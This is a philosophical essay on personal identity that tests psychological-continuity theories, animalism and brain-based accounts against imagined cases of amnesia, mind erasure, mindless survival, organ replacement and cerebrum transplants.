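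Parfit is more exact about how many connections are needed. He counts as direct connections memories, the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature. Connectedness comes in degrees. Between a person today and the same person yesterday there may be several thousand direct connections or only one, which would be too few. Parfit calls the relation strong connectedness when there are enough, and says there are certainly enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.

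Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because strong connectedness, like memory, is not transitive. Parfit today is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and Parfit yesterday was strongly connected to himself the day before, but Parfit today has far fewer connections to himself twenty years ago. He therefore defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On the psychological criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with that past person. The last condition covers imaginary operations in which one mind passes to two people.

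The condition about causes has three versions. On the narrow version, continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the person's brain. On the wide version, any reliable cause will do, and on the widest, any cause at all. Parfit preferred the two wider versions. He compared unusual causes to an artificial eye that sends the brain the same signals as a natural one. Even if people insisted that its owner did not really "see", what the owner had would be just as good as seeing.

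### The amnesia, erasure and mindless cases

Under these definitions, the woman in the amnesia case has a good chance of surviving. She has lost every memory of her past experiences, but she still believes most of what she believed before, wants many of the same things and has the same temper. She speaks Portuguese because she spoke it before the treatment. Parfit says that if such continuities are important enough to make someone the same person without memory, a person can survive complete amnesia, although Locke denied this. He adds that he would rather have amnesia than an operation that gave him a very different and obnoxious character.

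*Beyond Memory*, a recent essay in a newsletter about biostasis (preserving people in the hope of reviving them later), defends the same idea, and comes from people who hope to benefit from it. It asks what would have to last for revival to be worthwhile. It describes a patient who wakes with no memory of facts or events but might still have practised skills, preferences, emotional tendencies and a sense of humour. The essay concludes that someone who forgets the past but keeps their character may survive more fully than someone who remembers everything but has become a different sort of person. Its main argument is that many people would find this intuitive. But it does make clear that values and dispositions are a large part of what a psychological theory has to count, and that they can outlast the memory of how someone acquired them.

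In the erasure case, no belief, trait, plan or memory survives the renewal, so there are no direct connections between the day before and the day after. No chain of connections can cross that gap, however strong its links are on either side. On this theory, whoever wakes up in the clinic is not the woman who went in. Some versions of the theory might avoid this verdict by counting the bare capacity to think among the mental features that a person passes on. But every other healthy human being has that capacity too, and their defenders would have to explain why her having it depends on her earlier mental states and not simply on her having a working brain.

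The mindless case is just as clear, because a body that never thinks or feels has no mental states that could depend on hers. On this theory, she therefore stops existing at the moment of renewal, just as she does in the erasure case. After an erasure, somebody else eventually replaces her, whereas in the mindless case nobody does. Her family may well feel that an erased body learning to walk is better news than a body that will never wake up, but on this theory the person learning to walk would be someone else.

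### How much has to remain?

Parfit's threshold of half leaves some cases undecided. Suppose 10,000 direct connections hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. According to Parfit, 5,000 is enough and one is not, but he gives no verdict on 500 or 3,000. He says that because connectedness is a matter of degree, nobody can plausibly define exactly what counts as enough.

Another problem is that nobody has a way of counting the connections. If the woman's episodic memories made up 3,000 of the 10,000 connections, she would keep 7,000 after her renewal and clearly survive. If they made up 6,000, she would keep 4,000, and the definition would leave her case open. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Her Portuguese might be one connection, or one for every word she knows. A simple count also ignores importance. A memory of yesterday's breakfast and a lifelong hatred of cruelty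 would each count as one connection, although Parfit's own preference for amnesia over an obnoxious character suggests that he did not think all connections matter equally.

His threshold is also a fixed number, so a patient who loses the same proportion of her mental states each day can pass the test one day and fail it the next. Suppose a clinic destroys 40% of her remaining mental states each day and puts nothing in their place. After the first treatment she has 6,000 connections to the day before, which is more than half the normal number. After the second she has 3,600, which is less than half. If she were gaining new beliefs and memories as fast as she lost old ones, she might pass the test every day and could still end up with almost nothing of her original mind.

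Some definitions are looser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shoemaker's account, continuity requires only that some of your mental states be linked to earlier ones by a chain of connections. If an erasure went slightly wrong and left only a fear of dogs, Parfit would say that one connection is too few for survival. Under Shoemaker's definition, taken literally, the fear might be enough for the woman to survive, unless the requirement that her later states depend "in large part" on her earlier ones rules this out.

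*Beyond Memory* deals with such cases by saying that survival comes in degrees. This makes sense for psychological sameness, since someone can keep more or less of her old character, but it is harder to apply to numerical identity. A half-erased patient may have half of her old beliefs, but it is difficult to see how she could be half identical to the person who existed before the erasure. A psychological-continuity theorist can say that in borderline cases there is no definite answer to whether the original person still exists. Complete erasure is not a borderline case, and neither, on most ways of counting, is the amnesia case.

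### A new mind in the old brain

After an erasure, the brain starts learning again, and in twenty years it may support as rich a mind as it did before. On the narrow version of Parfit's criterion, this would not bring the woman back, even though the brain is hers. The criterion treats the brain's survival as necessary but not sufficient, because it also requires psychological continuity, which is a relation between mental states. Similarly, if someone rubs out a diary and another person writes a new one in the same notebook, the first diary is not restored. The new adult will have chains of memories, beliefs and intentions that reach back through her second education, but no further than the renewal.

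The body has the same genes, so the new mind might resemble the old one. If the earlier woman was impatient, the new woman might be too. But both would be impatient because of something in their common biology, as identical twins might be. This would not be a connection in Shoemaker's sense, because the earlier woman's impatience would not have caused the new woman's.

The case is harder if the family bring her up on the earlier woman's diaries. Some of her beliefs then depend on the earlier woman's, because she has read what the earlier woman thought. A defender of the narrow version can say that this is not the normal way for beliefs to persist in a mind, just as the companion's story is not the normal way for a climber to remember a shout. On the wide version, the method must be reliable, and an upbringing is a very unreliable way to copy a mind. The widest version allows any method, so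 its defenders' best reply is that the diaries contain too little. To restore strong connectedness, the family would have to recreate thousands of particular beliefs, desires and apparent memories, more than any diary contains. If a machine could do this perfectly, Parfit would accept the result as just as good as ordinary continuity, but there is no such machine in the erasure case.

### Sleep, infancy and the womb

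If erasing a mind ends the person, it may seem that a night without thought should too. Reid raised this objection against Locke. Consciousness stops in sound sleep, and Locke himself held that one thing cannot begin to exist twice, so if identity depends on consciousness, a person would be lost for good every time thought paused. In 1702, the English philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn had already defended Locke against a similar complaint, made in some pamphlets, that his view implied we wake up with new souls each morning. She replied that a soul that stops thinking for a while does not become a new soul, just as a moving body that comes to rest does not become a new body when it moves again.

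Her reply works well for sleep, especially alongside Shoemaker's account. A sleeper is not using her knowledge of Portuguese, but she still has it, and that knowledge explains why she can speak the language in the morning. After an erasure, thinking also starts again, but nothing the earlier woman knew or wanted explains what the new thoughts are about. The theory distinguishes the two cases by what lasts through the interval, however long it is. A patient would therefore survive ten years of unconsciousness if her beliefs stayed intact, but would not survive a clinic erasing her brain in a second.

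No adult remembers being newborn, so without overlapping chains of memory, the memory criterion implies that none of us was ever a baby. Hershenov (2007), in *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation*, argues that the criterion also makes later events responsible for earlier facts, and that it implies either that we can begin to exist more than once or that several people overlap where we thought there was one. The first problem might arise when an adult remembers being three. If the child and the adult are the same person only because of that memory, then something that happens decades later helps determine who the child already was. Hershenov argues that overlapping chains do not avoid these problems.

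Chains at least allow an adult to have once been a baby, since a baby's likes and early learning shape those of the toddler, and the toddler's shape those of the child. A newborn may fall short if the standard is half the connections in an ordinary adult's day, but a theorist could reasonably set a lower standard for simpler minds, because a baby has some connections from one day to the next. The woman who faces erasure would not meet any standard above zero, because she has no connections to the erased body.

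The theory cannot make the same allowance for an embryo or early foetus that has no mental states for later ones to depend on. So if psychological continuity is necessary for our survival, none of us was ever an embryo. Locke could accept this easily, because he could say that the embryo and the adult are the same man but not the same person. He even used the embryo to argue that a continued life makes someone the same man. The conclusion is harder to accept for anyone who thinks it plain that they were once in the womb. If you were once an embryo, you have already existed both before and after a complete break in psychological continuity. It would then be hard to argue that erasure must end your existence merely because it creates a similar break.

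### Is memory just one more link to count?

The repairs to Locke's theory made memory one kind of connection among many. Marya Schechtman, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, Chicago, thinks these repairs lost what made his view attractive. She argues that in the theories of Parfit, Shoemaker and others, memory only makes the contents of a mind resemble its earlier contents and links the two causally. She quotes the American philosopher David Lewis, who wanted his present mental states to have suitable successors, joined to them by similarity and causal dependence. Schechtman replies that a series of similar and causally linked moments could lack something Locke had in view, a person's experience of their past as part of the life they are still living.

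Her objection draws on research into how memory works. Psychologists now largely agree that remembering an event involves reconstructing it, often with changes. Someone may remember a colleague being at a meeting she missed, because she nearly always came. Such errors tend to be systematic and may even be useful, since planning depends more on knowing how things usually go than on knowing exactly what happened once. Remembering the past and imagining the future activate the same brain pathways. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard has suggested that memory may "not be for remembering", and Kourken Michaelian holds that an apparent memory can be genuine even if none of its information comes from the event itself. If Michaelian is right, quasi-memory is wrongly defined, because its definition requires a causal link that real memories sometimes lack.

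Schechtman proposes that people "borrow affect" from their pasts and futures. When they remember, imagine or wonder what might have been, they identify with the person they were or will be, and feel some of that person's emotions now. She thinks that doing this regularly gives people a strong sense of lasting through time and contributes to their identity, though she presents it as one part of a larger account.

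This makes the amnesia case look worse than a count of connections does. The woman keeps her Portuguese, her cello playing and her impatience, so on a generous count she has most of her mind. But she can no longer feel embarrassed about something she did at thirty, or enjoy her wedding again in memory. Knowing from a photograph that she was there would not replace that enjoyment. The loss is not total, because she could build up a new past from the day of her renewal and might still be able to look forward to things. Schechtman's account gives a reason to think that what she has lost is different in kind from a few thousand beliefs. It does not follow that she has stopped existing. A defender of Parfit could agree that the loss is terrible for her and add that it can be terrible for her only if she still exists.

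Elsewhere Schechtman has argued that what a memory means depends partly on the rest of the mind it belongs to, so moving it into a different mind would destroy some of its content. Suppose a clinic could restore only the memory of the wedding to an erased brain. The new mind would have an image of a crowded room, but it would not know who the people were, what a wedding is or why the bride was laughing. On Schechtman's view, that would be much less than the memory the woman had. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to her and two other critics, disputes this. It argues that the content of a mental state depends on how its owner relates to the surrounding world and society, and that amnesia makes Schechtman's view doubtful.

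## If we are animals, does the same person live on?

Animalists think survival doesn't depend on the mind, so for survival it doesn't matter how many beliefs or memories remain. On their view, the woman who enters the clinic is a human organism. If that organism keeps breathing, digesting and circulating its blood throughout the renewal, she comes out too, even if she has lost all her memories, beliefs and traits. Locke would have agreed that the same "man" comes out, but he thought the same person might not, whereas animalists think the person and the organism are one being.

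### What animalists claim

Animalism is primarily the claim that each of us is numerically identical with an animal, a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) distinguishes this from claims that sound similar. Someone who believes in immaterial souls might say that we "are" animals and mean only that our souls have animal bodies. Other philosophers mean that animals constitute us, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. The clay and the statue share the same location and matter, but squashing the clay would destroy only the statue, so they seem to be two things. On both of these views, you are distinct from the animal in your chair, whereas animalists think that you are that animal.

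They can still accept that gods or intelligent machines might be persons without being animals, and that some human animals, such as embryos, are not persons. They also don't have to think that we are "merely" animals, just as Descartes was not merely a philosopher but also a mathematician and a Frenchman.

Most philosophers have rejected animalism. Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all did, and Aristotle and his followers are the main exception. Olson estimated in 2003 that nine out of ten philosophers writing about personal identity either denied that we are animals or made claims that clearly conflicted with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), revised in February 2026, reports that animalists still seem to be a minority, though their number has grown. Philosophers also still disagree about how to state the view. Matthew Duncan thinks "we are animals"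 is either too weak to be interesting or too strong to be true. Andrew Bailey and Peter van Elswyk propose reading it as a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "dogs have four legs". According to the entry, it is not yet clear whether these disputes will affect the wider debate.

Being an animal does not by itself settle what a person can survive. In *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, Olson (2015) calls the bare claim that we are animals "weak animalism". "Strong animalism" adds several claims about animals, including that they persist through some kind of physical continuity that has nothing to do with psychology. Most opponents of animalism accept these added claims and deny only that we are animals. The verdict that the woman survives erasure depends on strong animalism's account of what keeps an animal in existence.

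### Does an animal have to be alive?

Olson and the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen hold that an animal lasts exactly as long as its life does. The materials in a living body are unstable, so an organism has to keep taking in new particles, building them into itself and getting rid of old ones. Olson compares this to water flowing through a fountain. When metabolism, breathing and circulation end for good, the animal no longer exists. It leaves behind a corpse, which on this view is not the animal and was never alive.

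David Mackie and Michael Ayers think that an animal can go on existing after it dies. On their view, it exists for as long as it keeps enough of the structure that natural development gave it and that makes it fit for life. A dog that dies in its sleep is still in its basket, dead. Ayers accepts that a dog could not have begun to exist lifeless, but he doesn't think it must stay alive to go on existing. Only a death violent enough to destroy its structure would end the animal's existence immediately.

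On this view, it is hard to say how much of the animal has to remain. Olson considers the proposal that an animal still exists wherever there are particles arranged as they are because of its life, and objects that a single surviving finger would then be the animal. Belshaw takes the objection further in *Animals, Identity and Persistence*. In his example, Alice dies of a heart attack while baking. The particles of her cake are arranged as they are largely because of what she was doing, so on this proposal she survives as a cake. Belshaw nevertheless believes that there are dead animals, and suggests that a body is the dead animal if it consists mostly of the particles the animal had at death, in mostly the same arrangement. He suspects that much of the dispute is about what to call a corpse, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a real disagreement about the nature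 of animals.

Both sides would agree that the patient survives an ordinary renewal, in which she stays alive and keeps her bodily structure. They might disagree if a clinic stopped her life for a while or took her body apart.

### Being a person for part of one's life

If the woman survives an erasure, she will for a time be unable to talk, reason or think about herself. Most animalists accept that she could exist in this state because they think that "person", like "student" or "teenager", describes a phase that someone can enter and leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists think that human animals ordinarily become persons at about the age of two, when they acquire the self-consciousness and rationality in Locke's definition. On this view, they stop being persons if they lose those abilities.

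Olson compares "person" with "locomotor", a word for anything that can move under its own power. A slug and a ballistic missile are both locomotors, but knowing this tells us very little about what either is or how long it could last. Similarly, calling something a person describes what it can do. Olson therefore prefers the wide question of what it takes for us to persist at all.

On this view, the woman stops being a person when the clinic erases her mind, and becomes one again after a few years of teaching. After twenty erasures, an animalist can say that one human being has been a person during twenty-one separate periods. This avoids the series of different persons that Reid objected to.

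### The thinking-animal argument

The best-known argument for animalism has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.

It follows that you are the animal. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and Olson argues that doing so is harder than it looks.

Few philosophers deny that there is an animal in the chair. Anyone who did would have to deny that organisms exist, perhaps because they believe that nothing can survive losing a single particle. But that would also rule out most of the other things we might be, including beings that animals constitute.

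Shoemaker denies that the animal thinks. He holds that a mental state has typical effects, and that these must occur in the same being that had the state. For example, your intention to stand up tends to make you stand up. Suppose surgeons moved your cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that does most of our thinking, into another head. Your intentions would have their typical effects in whoever received it. If those effects must occur in the original thinker, the thinker has moved with the cerebrum. Shoemaker believes that no animal could move with its cerebrum, and concludes that animals don't think.

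Olson replies that if human animals cannot think, then dogs cannot either, and it is hard to explain what stops a healthy animal from using its brain. Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, finds the weak step in the argument. A plausible theory requires only that a mental state would have the right effects in its owner under normal conditions. Removing an animal's cerebrum prevents those effects, but this does not show that the animal lacked the state beforehand, just as packing a wine glass in foam does not show that it isn't fragile.

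The remaining option is to accept that the animal thinks but deny that you are the only thinker in the chair. The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that an animal constitutes you, and that each of you has some properties only because the other does. Suppose a sculptor carves a three-metre statue of an ugly ogre from a piece of marble. The statue is three metres tall only because the marble is, and the marble is ugly only because it constitutes the statue. In the same way, Baker thought, you feel pain only because the animal does, and the animal can think of itself as itself only because it constitutes you. On this view, "the thinking being in your chair" is ambiguous, so the argument fails. Baker also held that a person lasts only as long as her first-person perspective, so the woman in the mindless case would no longer exist.

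Olson's main objection is that if there are two thinkers, you could not know which one you are. You may believe you are the one that isn't an animal, but the animal has the same evidence and believes the same thing about itself. The animal also seems to meet Locke's definition of a person, since it is intelligent and self-conscious. If so, there would be two persons in the chair, one of them with the persistence conditions of an animal.

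Harold Noonan's *Animalism versus Lockeanism* offers an answer to this. It defines the opposing view as the claim that any person who coincides with an animal is that animal. On Noonan's own account, the animal can think, but the word "I" refers only to the person. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is about you, and so is true. Madden doubts that "I" could refer only to the person, because a human being's ways of keeping track of itself apply equally well to the person and the animal. People also have conflicting beliefs about themselves. They tend to think that they would go with a transplanted cerebrum, which fits Noonan's person, but also that they were once foetuses, which fits the animal. If there were two candidates, "I" might not definitely refer to either.

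These answers challenge the critics, but animalists face a similar problem. Zimmerman (2008) shows in *Problems for Animalism* that other words can replace "human animal" in the argument. There is a hunk of matter in your chair that is shaped like you and has a working brain in its head. If it thinks, and you are the only thinker there, then you are a hunk of matter whose particles were scattered not long ago and soon will be again. Animalists cannot accept this. Van Inwagen avoids it by denying that such hunks exist, since he believes that only living organisms have parts. Olson is drawn to this view too. But then rocks and clouds don't exist either, and Zimmerman asks why we should trust our eyes about the animal in the chair if they mislead us about almost everything else. This is a serious objection, because the best reason for accepting the first premise is that it seems obvious.

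Stephan Blatti defends animalism with an argument from evolution rather than from thought. He argues that if we are not animals, then neither were our parents or any of our earlier ancestors, and evolutionary theory does not apply to us. Someone who believes that animals constitute us, without being identical to us, could reply that evolution explains those animals. Blatti's argument therefore works best against people who have not considered that view.

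Even if the thinking-animal argument succeeds, it supports only weak animalism. Olson points out that a similar argument could show that someone is a philosopher or a parent, but nobody would infer that a philosopher could not survive giving up philosophy. To decide whether the same person survives renewal, animalists also have to show that human animals can outlast their minds.

### The same animal after renewal

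Animalists cite vegetative patients and embryos, which were already a problem for psychological theories. In both cases, biologists and doctors would say that the same organism exists without a mind. If an animal can survive without a mind for months in the womb, it should also be able to survive without one at eighty.

If we are animals, the woman with amnesia is the same person as before. She has lost knowledge of her past, but the animal that got married in Lisbon is the one now playing the cello. If she stole something at seventy-nine, she is the thief, whether or not it would be fair to punish her. After an erasure, the being who has to learn to talk is still the woman who once spoke Portuguese, just as she is the same being who learned it as a child. In the gradual case, too, a single organism lives through all nine hundred years.

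In the mindless case, she survives but is never a person again. Seemuth Whaley (2021) writes in *Are We Animals?* that animalism implies that a human animal on life support is still one of us, even with no possibility of consciousness. Olson thinks this matches what people ordinarily believe. When someone falls into a vegetative state, relatives may decide he is no longer a person, but they don't usually think that he has stopped existing and that something else is lying in the bed. Madden adds that they may long for more time beside him before the doctors switch off the machines.

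This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also sit with the dead. A family keeping watch over their father's corpse need not believe that he still exists, unless they agree with Mackie that the corpse is him. The belief that we were once foetuses is better evidence, since few people would deny that an ultrasound picture from before their birth shows them.

None of this implies that such survival is worth having. Olson himself says that relatives may conclude that the patient's life no longer has any value, though the patient is still there. The woman could accept animalism and still refuse the treatment because she would get nothing from a thousand years of unconscious breathing. David Shoemaker (not the Sydney Shoemaker of the functionalist argument) writes in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* that many animalists admit their view explains our practical concerns about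 identity badly.

### Which treatments would end the animal?

Replacing cells slowly would not harm the animal, because organisms replace their matter all the time. For an animalist, the patient would also survive having her whole neocortex replaced in one operation, just as she would survive a liver transplant, if her vital functions continued, even though the operation might wipe out her mind.

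Olson thinks an artificial limb never becomes part of an animal, which just gets smaller and has something attached to it. He and Baker agree that a biological organism could not become an inorganic machine. On this view, rejuvenating people by replacing every organ with metal and plastic would be more dangerous than erasing their minds, because the animal would cease to exist at some point, even if every memory were preserved.

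The brainstem, which controls breathing and other vital functions, is the most disputed organ. In his 1997 book *The Human Animal*, Olson imagined surgeons destroying someone's brainstem and immediately replacing it with a perfect duplicate. He concluded that the patient would not survive, because for perhaps a thousandth of a second nothing would be coordinating the body's life. Belshaw replies that surgeons could avoid any gap by connecting the patient to a machine first. Olson would object that a body controlled by a machine is not an animal. But someone with a pacemaker is still an animal, and Belshaw sees no good reason to treat an artificial brainstem so differently if the body works just as well. A treatment that renewed a living brainstem a few cells at a time would avoid most of these difficulties.

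Suspending life is harder to assess. Suppose the clinic freezes the woman, repairs her cells and then warms her up. In a later paper, Olson suggests that an organism perishes when its life stops and nothing can restart it. If so, she still exists in the freezer as long as revival is possible. Belshaw notes that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thousandth of a second without coordination is fatal. Van Inwagen has described a frozen cat as "a living corpse", while Belshaw thinks it is neither living nor a corpse. Mackie and Ayers have a simpler answer, that the woman exists throughout if freezing preserves enough of her structure, even if nobody ever finds a way to revive her.

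### Is the polyp the same jellyfish?

The most extreme treatment would return the body to something like an embryo. *Turritopsis dohrnii* does this when it collapses into a cyst and develops into a polyp. Boero, one of the first scientists to study the animal, recalls in *Everlasting life* that a little pinch with tweezers was enough to start the change, and compares it to a butterfly turning back into a caterpillar.

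On Olson's view, the jellyfish remains the same animal if a single life continues through the cyst. Losing its tentacles and bell would not matter, just as it doesn't matter that an adult human looks nothing like an embryo. But the cyst's cells would have to keep working together to maintain the whole, and biologists' descriptions suggest different answers about whether they do. In Boero's account, a mildly stressed adult turns into a ball of tissue and then a polyp, with no mention of death. But according to Scales, in *They dodge death by hitting rewind*, the jellyfish die and then regenerate, and polyps can grow from the cells of a dead adult that has collapsed into mush. If the adult has died and only its separate cells are alive, an animalist like Olson should say that the polyp is a new animal made from the old one's cells. Both things may happen, in which case some of these jellyfish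 survive the change and others don't.

Mackie and Ayers would judge by structure, and very little of the adult's structure remains in the cyst, so the adult probably no longer exists. But they cannot say that every great change of structure ends an animal, because then no caterpillar would survive to become a moth. They could reply that a caterpillar changes by developing normally, while the jellyfish undoes its development. However, it is not obvious why the direction of the change should matter if every stage leads naturally to the next.

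The American Museum of Natural History's *The Immortal Jellyfish* asks whether an organism is still the same individual after replacing all its cells, and notes that its genes are the same. Sharing genes cannot be enough for numerical identity, since identical twins share their genes but are two people. The article also describes a study that found essentially identical *Turritopsis* in oceans around the world, and a jellyfish off Japan is not the same animal as one off Panama.

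Even if the polyp is the old jellyfish, the new adults seem not to be. Polyps form a colony, which releases new adults. Suppose it releases two, and a fish eats one. The survivor is not the one the fish ate, so they are two different animals, and the old jellyfish cannot be both. Nothing favours one over the other, so it seems to be neither. The natural conclusion is that the old jellyfish, if it still exists, is the polyp or the colony, and the new adults are its offspring. It has grown young, but it will never be an adult again. The family line could go on without limit, but each adult in it would be a different animal.

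A human being might face the same problem. If a treatment returned the woman's body to the state of an early embryo, the embryo might split, as some embryos do, and develop into twins. She could not be both girls. In *Reduce, Reuse, or Recycle?*, Skrzypek (2024) treats splitting as one of two major worries for animalism. The other is that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has survived. He argues that followers of Aquinas avoid both worries because they believe each human animal has an immaterial soul that makes it the same animal over time. This solution works only if such souls exist. If they don't, an animalist would probably have to say that the woman stopped existing when the embryo divided, though nothing died.

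### Would you go with your brain?

The most influential objection to animalism comes from imaginary brain transplants. In Seemuth Whaley's version, you have an untreatable illness, so surgeons move your brain into another body. The patient wakes up delighted to have a healthy new body. She remembers your life and thinks she is you, and most people who hear the story agree with her. But animalists have to say that you are the sick animal the surgeons left behind, and that somebody else has your brain.

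The objection works best if the surgeons move only the cerebrum. Francescotti (2021) notes that Olson and van Inwagen both allow that a whole brain, with suitable support, might count as an organism, so an animalist could say that the animal had shrunk to the size of its brain and moved with it. But a cerebrum alone does not seem to be an organism, and the body that loses it can go on breathing. If you would go with your cerebrum and the animal would stay behind, then you were never the animal, because nothing can be separated from itself.

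Olson replies that we have understandable reasons for getting this case wrong. In real life, nobody transplants cerebrums, so someone who has your memories and character is always you. We also care more about who has a person's mind than about who has her body, and may mistake this concern for a belief about identity. Mental continuity also cannot always be enough to make someone you. If surgeons put each half of your cerebrum into a different head, two people would be mentally continuous with you, and you could not be both of them. Olson asks his readers whether it is harder to accept that you would not go with your cerebrum or that one of the premises about the animal in your chair is false. He finds it easier to give up the belief about the transplant.

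That comparison would be more convincing if the transplant raised only one problem. Mark Johnston asks what happens while the cerebrum is between bodies. If it stays conscious, someone is having experiences. Animalists say that you are on the operating table without a cerebrum, so the one having them must be someone else. But it is strange that surgeons could create a new person just by cutting away the tissue around a cerebrum. If that person was there before the operation, then there were already two thinkers in your head, which animalists wanted to avoid.

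Madden thinks that animalists should accept the popular verdict and say that the animal goes with its cerebrum. He defended the same idea earlier in *Human Persistence*. An organism lasts because its earlier states help to maintain later ones, and different organisms do this in different ways. The bacterium *E. coli* switches on the machinery for digesting lactose when its preferred sugar runs low. Animals maintain themselves partly by perceiving and learning, and humans also rely on memory, reasoning and language. If so, psychology is part of the biology of a human animal. On the version of the view that fits the transplant verdict, either bodily or mental continuity alone can keep the animal in existence, but if the two separate, the animal goes with its mind.

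Olson finds the consequences very hard to believe. If surgeons removed your cerebrum intact and then destroyed it, you would die, even though the body on the table was still breathing. If they destroyed it inside your head, you would survive in a vegetative state. There would also be too many animals. Most people would count two in the transplant story, the donor and the recipient. But if animals go with their cerebrums, removing each cerebrum leaves behind a new, empty-headed animal, which makes four. Putting your cerebrum into one of the empty heads would then destroy the animal already there, merely by giving it an organ it lacked.

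The transplant objection bears less directly on erasure than on animalism, whoever is right about transplants. The popular verdict is that you survive if your mind continues elsewhere. The woman facing erasure needs to know whether she can survive without that, because her mind won't continue anywhere after the treatment. On the version of Madden's view that gives priority to the mind, she survives both the erasure and the mindless case, since her body continues and nothing else has her psychology. But if the transplant story shows that we are not animals, she can no longer infer that she survives from the fact that the animal does.

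## Does it matter whether the brain survives and stays conscious?

Even if the woman facing erasure is not an animal, she might survive it, because her existence might depend on her brain and not on what it has stored. Psychological-continuity theorists think she is gone in both the erasure case and the mindless case, and animalists think she survives both. Several philosophers think she survives erasure, because her brain can still support consciousness, but does not survive in the mindless case, because it can't. They disagree about what has to continue, and this matters most when a treatment replaces brain tissue instead of erasing what it stores.

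### Core psychology

Peter Unger, a philosopher at New York University, divides a person's mind into two parts. Core psychology consists of basic capacities that nearly all human beings share, such as those for conscious experience, simple reasoning and forming simple intentions. Distinctive psychology is everything that makes one mind different from another, including memories, tastes and temper. Unger holds that a person survives if her core psychology continues and a physically continuous brain supports it throughout. In *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Unger (1990) calls the account "psychologically aimed" and "physically based", and complains that Parfit, Shoemaker and others have "vastly" underrated physical continuity.

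An erasure destroys only distinctive psychology. If the clinic wipes what the woman's brain has stored but leaves the brain able to think and feel, she survives. Unger doesn't need to show that this ability depends on her earlier mental states, because he thinks the ability is still hers if the same brain supports it.

*The Survival of the Sentient* (Unger, 2000) also describes the reverse of an erasure, in which a patient's upper brain dies from lack of oxygen and surgeons implant a different one that happens to be exactly like the old one when it last worked. The patient wakes up with what seem to be all the old memories. Unger concludes that this is somebody else, because the original patient would have had no selfish reason to accept pain beforehand to spare the new one worse pain afterwards. On this view, a person can survive the erasure of their brain's contents, but having the same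 contents in a different brain is not enough for survival.

Unger's condition determines when this woman exists, and the brain determines which person she is. One might object that core psychology is much the same in everyone and so cannot make her the person she is, but the condition doesn't require it to. An animalist can likewise say that each animal needs its own breathing to continue, even though breathing is much the same in everyone.

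The thinking-animal argument is a bigger problem for Unger. He holds that a sentient being exists when, and only when, its mind does, and he applies this to a pet dog called Oscar as well as to people. Scientists put Oscar's brain in a vat, where it stays conscious, and keep his body alive on a table. A bomb that destroyed the vat would end Oscar but leave his body, while one that destroyed the table would do the reverse. Unger infers that Oscar and his body were always two things, even when they shared all their matter. He admits that this puzzles him and leaves it for another occasion. At one point he considers three Oscars in the same place: the sentient being, the animal and the body. Anyone who believes that only one of them thinks will want an explanation.

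### The embodied mind

In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan also treats a person and her organism as two things, and argues that each therefore needs its own account of death. A person ceases to exist when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, whereas an organism dies when it stops functioning as an integrated whole. In the mindless case, the woman would cease to exist on the first day, though her organism might live for another thousand years.

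McMahan later developed this into the embodied mind account. Lyreskog (2021), in *Withering Minds*, quotes his criterion as "physical and functional continuity of the brain". The brain needs only enough continuity to preserve certain basic capacities, above all the capacity for consciousness. This is a weaker requirement than Unger's, since someone might be conscious without being able to reason. McMahan also recognises organisational continuity, the survival of the brain's internal structure, on which memory and character depend. He does not require it for survival, but he thinks losing it weakens a person's reason to care about her own future.

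An erasure preserves the first two kinds of continuity but destroys most of the third. McMahan should therefore say that the woman will still exist afterwards, but that before the erasure she has much less reason than usual to care about what will happen to her after it.

Lyreskog finds this combination hard to believe and invents a patient to show why. Fenix is 65 and has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. He is only partly conscious and recognises nobody. Doctors give him an experimental treatment that gradually regrows his brain tissue, and after three years he is as mentally able as other people of 68. But the old tissue is gone, and with it his memories, values, interests and relationships. On McMahan's account, Fenix has survived both the disease and the cure because his brain never completely stopped supporting consciousness. Yet on the same account, before he became ill, he had little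 reason to care about the man who would recover. Lyreskog replies that if Fenix survives, he should care a great deal, and his family should celebrate. Lyreskog thinks it more plausible that Fenix does not survive, and that another man has taken over his body and may now be living with his family.

Lyreskog therefore adds a condition to McMahan's. A person survives only if she also keeps her personality and her deepest values and relationships. She does not have to keep her memories, so the woman in the amnesia case can survive, but the woman in the erasure case cannot.

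The argument for this revision assumes that survival and self-concern cannot diverge so much. McMahan denies this, so he can accept the description of Fenix and reject the conclusion. Another problem is that if relationships are necessary for survival, a woman who keeps her character but loses everyone she loves in a disaster may be in danger of ceasing to exist, which is hard to believe. Requiring only personality and values would avoid this problem but bring the revision much closer to the psychological theories McMahan was trying to replace.

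### The part that thinks

Late in his life, Parfit came to agree with McMahan that each of us is the conscious, thinking, controlling part of a human animal, rather than the animal itself. This gave him an answer to the thinking-animal argument. An animal digests its food by having a stomach that digests it, and nobody objects that this makes too many digesters. In the same way, the animal in your chair thinks only by having a part that thinks, and you are that part.

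Parfit's view also answers Johnston's question about a cerebrum that stays conscious between bodies, since the thinker was there all along as a part of the animal. On the same view, a person whose mind is permanently gone no longer exists, even if the body is still alive. To show that ordinary people already think somewhat like this, Parfit cites the gravestone of Nancy Cruzan, an American woman who spent seven years in a vegetative state. Her parents wrote that she "departed" on the date her brain was damaged and was "at peace" on the later date when her body died.

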